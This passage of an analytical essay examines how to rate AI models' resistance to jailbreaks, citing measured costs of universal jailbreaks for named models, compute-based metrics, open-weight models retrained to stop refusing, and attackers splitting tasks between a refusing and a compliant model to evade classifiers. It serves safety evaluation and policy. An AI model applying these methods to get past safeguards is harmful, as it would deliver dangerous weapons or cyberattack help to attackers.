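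The testers also change. Davies reports that every time defenders made progress, his team built more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours of the team's work in 2026 may therefore be a stronger attack than seven hours in 2025.

Companies sometimes report a total number of hours instead. The title of Anthropic's first paper on its Constitutional Classifiers includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". Such a total can mislead, because 1,000 people who each try for three hours add up to 3,000 hours, though nobody has spent a full day on the problem. A record of many short attempts is good evidence about casual attackers but weaker evidence about a persistent specialist. Davies's team, working with Anthropic, found and reported several attacks on the classifiers, and the team and Anthropic then worked to fix the weaknesses.

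In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gave a longer estimate. He said his team takes on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems. The best safeguards have probably improved since Davies's talk, but the two estimates come from different teams testing different models, so nobody can tell by how much.

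### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, assigns a price to jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester picked another 500. They tried all 1,500 on four leading models in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

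Each domain has 72 harmful requests. Half are technical questions with no stated purpose, and half openly state a harmful one. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 (75 per cent). Running every combination on the full set would have cost too much, so each first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain and then on half of another 24. An answer counted only if automated graders found it compliant, relevant to the request and detailed enough to be useful.

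| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The table counts a jailbreak once if it is universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations passed, against 6 per cent of the random ones. The prices therefore apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit but doesn't know which techniques work best. They include the fees for using the models but not the wages of the people who built the toolkit.

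FAR.AI calculates the average cost of a jailbreak by dividing its total bill by the number it found. For Grok 4.5, where it found 63, that implies a bill of about $3,700. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but can't count on finding it with a sixty-third of that spending, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what a single attacker would spend. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on 103 requests, about the number needed to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time and one that works 75 per cent of the time. The estimate rises if the successful combinations closely resemble each other, because a search is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten separate ideas.

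By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks costs $206. It costs $954 if the attacker skips the quick check and runs every combination on all 103 requests. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24, based on the simple average. All three figures are for the same model, domain and attacks.

The launch post also seems to overstate one result. According to the post, a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models.

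### When the search finds nothing

FAR.AI had no successes against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate a cost per success. Instead, it estimated a minimum cost using the same rule that gives sample sizes for failure rates. If 1,000 independent combinations all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations work. An attacker who draws combinations at random would then need to test at least 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333, on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of one test gives the minimum. If each test cost $10, for example, the minimum would be about $3,300.

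FAR.AI's own bound is about $14,200 for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is better protected than Sol. The bound also depends on how long the testers search. Another 1,000 failed attempts would double it without making the model any safer.

Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95 per cent confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This claim is too strong, because $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one among the first 100 tried, for about $4,300.

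A bigger limitation is that FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target. Each adaptive attack needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations and requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, against which fixed attacks stop making progress. The bound therefore leaves out the method that a capable attacker would probably use on Fable 5 or Sol. Gleave's estimate of weeks partly makes up for this omission. At an invented wage of $100 an hour, three weeks of expert work would cost $12,000, slightly less than the bound.

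The biology results also need some caution. People who checked a sample of the answers found that the automated graders had missed 33 per cent of the true jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11 per cent for cyberattacks. These errors can't be spread evenly across the biology jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the 75 per cent test in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. With evenly spread errors, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would have scored only 67 per cent. Some of the apparent strength of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology may still come from the graders' errors. This matters less for Fable 5 and Sol, which also held in the other four domains.

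### From a price to a tier

Despite these problems, FAR.AI's tests come close to sorting safeguards by the attacker they can resist. As a baseline, the testers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, as a persistent novice might. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. The random search represents someone with a set of known tricks, and the expert's list represents someone who also knows how to choose between them.

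On the scale for the hypothetical biology assistant, level 2 means withstanding one person who spends a free weekend trying other people's jailbreaks. Outside biology, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fell short of level 2 in July 2026, while Fable 5 and Sol appeared to meet it. Level 3 means withstanding a specialist team for several months, which a test without adaptive attacks can't establish.

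FAR.AI has turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer has to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that nobody can reliably get dangerous help with a known or easily discovered combination of these techniques. FAR.AI argues that failing proves a safeguard is behind the state of the art, while passing doesn't prove it is secure. It seems right to read any test of an attacker tier this way. However, the standard is based on defences that other companies already use, so its requirements will change as those defences do.

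FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out. Another testing company, Gray Swan, has already published results for newer models, but its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance in November 2026 was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Converting these figures into dollars would also require knowing how much the chance changes with repeated attempts.

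### Counting the computing

The price of an attack depends partly on what a company charges for its model, which has nothing to do with how well the safeguards work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations performed by the target model, any model that writes the attacks and the model that judges the answers. It plots the share of harmful requests that get an answer against the average computing used per request. It summarises this "risk-compute curve" by the amount of computing at which half of the requests have succeeded.

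The curve shows a difference that can be missing from an attack success rate. If one model's safeguards fail on the first try and another's on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100 per cent after ten tries, although breaking the second takes about ten times as much work.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten queries per request. On the final version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, fixed templates reached the halfway point after about 26 trillion operations per request. Having another model rewrite the prompts took 72 trillion, and a search that needs access to the model's weights took 504 trillion. Testing with only the search would therefore make the model look almost 20 times as resistant as testing with only templates. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so a rating should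 be based on that method. The Common Criteria similarly score a product by the easiest successful attack.

Comparisons between models also depend on the attack. Breaking the largest of three Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest when the attacker used the model's weights to search for a jailbreak, but less than three times as much when the attacker used templates.

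These quantities are too small to deter anyone. Even the most compute-intensive method took at most ten hours on one graphics card to work through 200 requests, or three minutes per request. The unit would be more informative for well-defended commercial models, but the calculation requires the number of parameters, which companies often keep secret. The calculation also leaves out the effort of inventing the templates.

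### How skill becomes cheap

An attacker tier specifies a level of skill, so a rating goes out of date when that skill becomes easier to obtain. This can happen overnight if somebody posts a specialist's jailbreak, which is why Anthropic's severity scale scores discoverability. Companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work poorly, but they could still build most of their toolkit from the ideas behind public jailbreaks. According to the launch post, anyone could find some of the building blocks with about fifteen minutes of searching.

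AI models can also supply an attacker's skill. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because a model with safeguards often refuses to help attack another. Each attacker used up to four methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

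The measure of capability was the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), known as its logit, and subtract the target's logit from the attacker's to get the gap between them. For the typical target in the study, the best fit is

logit of the success rate = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the target scores 60 per cent on the exam, the formula predicts that an attacker that scores 40 per cent will succeed on 10 per cent of requests, one that scores 60 per cent will succeed on 31 per cent, and one that scores 80 per cent will succeed on 71 per cent. If a company tested its model when the best freely available attacker scored 60 per cent, and someone later released one that scored 80 per cent, the predicted success rate would more than double without any change to the company's model. Panfilov and colleagues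 therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

The same formula predicts that attackers whose skill stays fixed, including people, will have less success against each new generation of models. But in a competition that Davies's team helped to run, more capable models were only slightly harder for people to jailbreak. Two details of the 2025 study help explain the difference. Most of its targets were open models without a company's classifiers around them. Four early Llama models also resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of stricter safety training, and later Llama models lost that advantage. The study is therefore better evidence that attackers are improving than it is evidence of how long any particular commercial safeguard will last.

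Automated search methods are starting to do work that once needed a specialist, and Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published one in 2026.

### Patches and updates

Patching helps the defender. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but Gleave points out that a developer that finds a jailbreak can cheaply retrain the classifiers around the model. He compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use draws attention and leads to a patch.

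A measure of resistance should include how long a jailbreak keeps working. Suppose a group needs 60 days of help from a model, and each jailbreak takes an expert 15 days to find and works for ten days before the developer blocks it. The group would need six jailbreaks and 90 days of expert work. If the developer took 60 days to block a jailbreak, the group would need only one, which would take 15 days of work. A test that measures only the time needed to find a jailbreak would give the same result in both cases. Blocking jailbreaks doesn't help, however, if the attacker needs only a few answers and gets them on the first day.

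Gleave argued for a decade that attackers would keep the upper hand. He now thinks defenders can win here, because an attack succeeds only if the model complies with a harmful request for thousands of words without any safeguard detecting it. Davies was less hopeful in December 2025, describing the field as "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. Both may be right, for attackers of different capability. Gleave himself thinks current safeguards can deter some attackers but probably not states or well-funded criminal gangs.

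Updates can also make a model easier to break. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Tulu 3 became less resistant during training. Templates succeeded within ten tries on 50 per cent of requests after the first stage of further training and on 90 per cent after the last. A developer that tested the earlier version and released the later one would have published the wrong rating.

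### Why industrial levels seem to last

The IEC's list of system requirements for each security level dates from 2013, and a plant's controllers may stay largely unchanged for years. AI companies change their products much faster. Within four months of the leaderboard's launch, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released successors to the models on it.

But part of the difference comes from what the ratings measure. An SL 3 certificate covers only a controller's features, so if attackers get better tools, the certificate remains accurate while the protection gets weaker. An AI rating based on attacks measures the protection itself, so a new test can reveal the decline. The industrial scale may therefore be no more durable, and its decline may just take longer to notice.

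### False precision and expiry dates

A critic could reasonably object that labels such as "level 3" imply more precision than any of these tests can deliver. FAR.AI, for example, groups its cost estimates into Weak (below $500), Moderate ($500 to $5,000) and Strong (above $5,000). For cyberattacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating changes from Moderate ($581) to Strong (about $6,200) if the attacker skips a quick check of each combination, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

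The ranking of the models is much more stable. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to jailbreak under every assumption Timm and colleagues varied, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Fable 5 and Sol cost far more than either. This kind of test can therefore support the claim that one model is better protected than another, but it doesn't yet show where to set the boundaries between tiers.

Developers also disagree about which findings matter. Gleave says that when his team reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak, one company replied that the issue was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a common severity scale, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

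One answer to the critic is to publish the tier with the test conditions and an expiry date. For the biology assistant, the rating might read: "On 1 December 2026, three teams with at least two years' experience each spent 200 hours attacking the assistant. None found a jailbreak that worked on 75 per cent of 72 requests about weaponising a pathogen. Valid until 1 March 2027." Readers can judge this modest claim for themselves. They can see, for example, that 200 hours is well short of the several months that level 3 assumes.

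Some testers already date their results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests. According to a notice at the top, the article shows results as of its launch on 1 December, and a separate page has the current ones.

An expiry date on a rating deals only with ageing. A result that was imprecise from the start needs to be reported as a range or tested by more teams. How long a rating should last is also a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly such ratings go out of date. Three months seems a sensible start, with an earlier expiry if somebody publishes a working jailbreak or releases a much stronger open model.

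If every change to a classifier cancelled the rating, a company that patches weekly would never have a valid one and would have a reason to patch less often. The company could instead keep the rating after a small update by showing that every attack in a stored collection still fails, but a new model would need a new test.

### A test that could settle it

An experiment could show whether attacker tiers measure anything stable. The organisers would first grade perhaps ten teams on practice models with known weaknesses, so that "skilled" has a specific meaning. Each team would then attack several systems identified only by code names. One system would appear twice, and another would be a copy with a deliberately weakened classifier. The teams would attack the systems in different orders, because a method that works on one may save time on the next. The organisers would record the hours, fees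 and, where possible, computing that each team used to reach its first universal jailbreak on each system. If ten teams spent up to 100 hours on each of five systems, wages at $100 an hour would cost at most $500,000.

The organisers would also keep a frozen copy of each system. After three and six months, new teams of the same graded skill would attack both the frozen copy and the current version. If teams broke the frozen copy faster than before, the cause would have to be better attacks or tools, since the system hadn't changed. Any difference in results between the two versions would show how much the developer's updates had helped or hurt.

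Tiers would deserve some trust if equally skilled teams got similar results, stronger teams succeeded sooner, and the weakened copy resisted attacks less well than the original. If results varied as much between equally skilled teams on one system as they did for a single team across all five systems, a tier would depend more on which team ran the test than on the safeguard.

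## What should be rated: a model, a service or every model within reach?

An IEC 62443 level applies to one zone of one plant. Someone who wants to poison a particular town has to get into that town's waterworks, so a poorly defended plant elsewhere is no use to them. Most people who want dangerous help from AI don't need it from a particular model. If one model refuses, they can try another, so a good rating for one model may have little bearing on how easily people can get the help.

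### The weakest capable model

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. An attacker refused by one company will probably try several others, until they give up, attract attention or find a model whose safeguards they can break. Moving between companies also makes bans less effective, because a ban at one company leaves the person's accounts elsewhere open.

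The argument applies only to models that are capable enough to help. Suppose an attacker can choose among three models, and experts have scored how much each could help with a certain kind of attack:

| Model | Help it can give (0 to 100) | Cost of getting past its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 60 | Nothing |
| Weakly protected service | 70 | $300 |
| Well-protected service | 90 | $14,000 |

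The attacker gets 60 points of help with $100, 70 with $1,000 and 90 with $20,000. The third model's safeguards control access to only the last 20 points. Spending more on them won't prevent a catastrophe that requires 60 points of help, but they are the main obstacle to one that requires 80.

This is also the reply to the weakest-model argument. The strongest models offer help that nobody can get elsewhere, and their safeguards keep that help from attackers until unprotected models catch up. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks applies the same logic by giving no points for capability gain if weaker models can do the same. Which side is right about a given danger depends on how capable the unprotected models are and how fast they catch up.

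### Models anyone can download

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can often retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

Some open-weight models are easy to misuse even without retraining. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison isn't neutral.

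CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

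CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, measures what retraining adds. The researchers retrained Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. A model that gets 80 per cent of the questions right but complies with 10 per cent of the requests would score 0.08. If retraining raised its compliance to 95 per cent without changing its knowledge, it would score 0.76. In the experiment, the gap between the original and retrained versions widened as the models got larger, because larger models know more. The Llama 3 models are old by now, but the same reasoning should apply to newer ones.

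Only one person has to do the retraining, because others can download the altered copy. So even if the original model refuses well, it is hard to see how published weights could meet even level 2 on the biology assistant's scale, which covers amateurs using other people's methods. The weights could still meet level 1, which covers only accidents.

The developer's hosted version of a model may deserve a higher level than the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, but critics say such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that tests of Z.ai's service could give different results, especially for safeguards. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3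 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, but it can't enforce that promise on copies people run themselves.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models trail the best closed models in general ability by only months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

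Of the 93 days, 29 came after the release of Kimi's weights, so Fable 5.1 was ahead of every downloadable model on this index for 64 days. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so a restricted or unreleased model could have had a longer lead.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag in general ability since January was four months. AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

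These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones but only four to six on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare for a public test. A regulator who relied on public scores might think the lead had ended months before it did.

A trailing model can still be dangerous. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Yet *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users.

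Open models can also be cheaper for an attacker. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 got further in the simulation than the two open models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

The value of a lead depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Less than six months later, the same team judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits by itself. The restriction had given defenders some months, though SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's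 choice. The same number of months would help less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than patching a browser.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, does not think the end of the lead is a disaster. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, with more incidents but no step change in risk. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might be the wrong word. If he is right, the weakest-model argument still holds, but its consequences are less serious. His evidence covers only cyberattacks in the first months after GLM-5.3's release.

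### Tasks split among models

An attacker can combine models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies. Together the two produced hacking scripts, insecure code and manipulative posts much more often than either did alone, even though the strong model received only requests that looked harmless.

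In the three-model example, an attacker might therefore get more than 70 points of help without jailbreaking the best-protected model. That model's classifiers would have nothing obvious to block, and its developer could truthfully report that no jailbreak had succeeded. The models in the 2024 study are old, and monitoring a user's whole history may now catch some of these attempts, but each company normally sees only the requests sent to its own models.

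This affects how testers should rate a single service. A team that attacks the biology assistant should be allowed to use the best open-weight models alongside it, because a real attacker can. The team should also count the attack as successful if the assistant contributed something the open-weight models couldn't, even if no single answer broke a rule. Graders who look at one answer at a time would miss such an attack.

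### One model, several services

A single security level for the model behind both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be wrong for at least one of them. A member of the public has to defeat Fable 5's classifiers to get serious help with a cyberattack, while a dishonest employee of a Mythos 5 partner may be able to get that help from Mythos 5 just by asking.

GovAI recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) similarly distinguishes between tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on what people can do. These tests support different conclusions. For example, when CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, it switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it notes that the public versions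 have those safeguards on. The comparison shows which model is more capable, but an ordinary attacker may still get more help from the less capable one.

Even one service can contain several models. A test of Fable 5 should include the answers Claude Opus 4.8 gives to blocked requests. Anthropic planned to offer Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own products. If those platforms check their customers differently or keep different records, a result from Anthropic's website may not apply to them.

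### Zones, conduits and identity checks

IEC 62443 already has a way to describe equipment that needs different levels of protection in different places. Part of it carries over to AI:

| Industrial term | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the parallel breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | One service, meaning a model with its safeguards and a defined group of users | The attacker may get the same help from another company's service |
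| Conduit | A controlled route between services, such as the application process for a trusted account | Users can copy text from one model to another |
| Compensating countermeasure | Identity checks and closer monitoring for users who get weaker classifiers | A dishonest user may pass the checks and ask for what honest users ask for |

The parallel is weakest for the conduit, the connection between two zones. A plant's owner can route all traffic between zones through a filter and look for cables that bypass it. An AI company controls how a customer gets a trusted account, but not what the customer does with the answers. Nobody can put a filter between one company's model and an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, which is why an attacker can succeed by splitting a task between them.

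Compensating measures fit better. Identity checks and closer monitoring can make up for relaxed classifiers, much as a gateway can make up for a controller's missing login factor. The protection then depends heavily on the identity check, so an attacker will try to get past that check instead of looking for a jailbreak.

Suppose jailbreaking the public version of a model costs $14,000, while a stolen account with trusted access costs $2,000 and needs no jailbreak. An attacker can then get the same help for $2,000, and a better classifier on the public version won't raise that price. To rate the trusted version, a company would have to hire people to try to apply under false names, steal passwords or recruit an insider, as well as the usual jailbreak testers.

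The number of trusted users also matters. If each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent with 20 partners and 87 per cent with 200. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows how a trusted-access programme can become less secure as it grows, even if every new partner is as careful as the first. A company should therefore reassess the rating when it admits many more users, as well as when it changes the model.

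Identity checks are harder for a public service, as Anthropic found in June when it couldn't tell which Fable 5 users were foreign nationals. Raters should assume that anyone might be using a public service unless the company can show otherwise.

### What one label covers

A hospital that wants to buy the biology assistant mainly needs to know whether someone could misuse it through the hospital's own accounts. The hospital can learn this from a label that names the service, the users, the type of misuse and the date of the test. The label stops applying if the hospital's technicians switch off a filter or give the assistant new tools. If the label gave only the model's name, the hospital would have to guess whether the testers had used the same version with the same safeguards.

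FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public procurement. A company that wants the contract then has to fix its safeguards. If it offers the same service to everyone, attackers lose one of their easier options, although they can still use services the government didn't buy. Finding weak services so that they can be fixed is probably the best reason to rate services individually, even if the weakest one sets the overall level. A procurement condition does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

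A regulator, unlike the hospital, has to determine whether an attacker can get the help anywhere. It would need a second record alongside the labels, listing the most dangerous help each attacker tier can get from any available model or combination of models. The entry for amateurs seeking help with cyberattacks would have changed when GLM-5.3's weights came out, even if every closed service had kept its rating.

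Such a record has to include open-weight models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models could be included without being banned, since defenders use them too. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. The regulator could use the record to see when a closed model's safeguards no longer protected any capability unavailable elsewhere, and when money would do more good if spent on patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.
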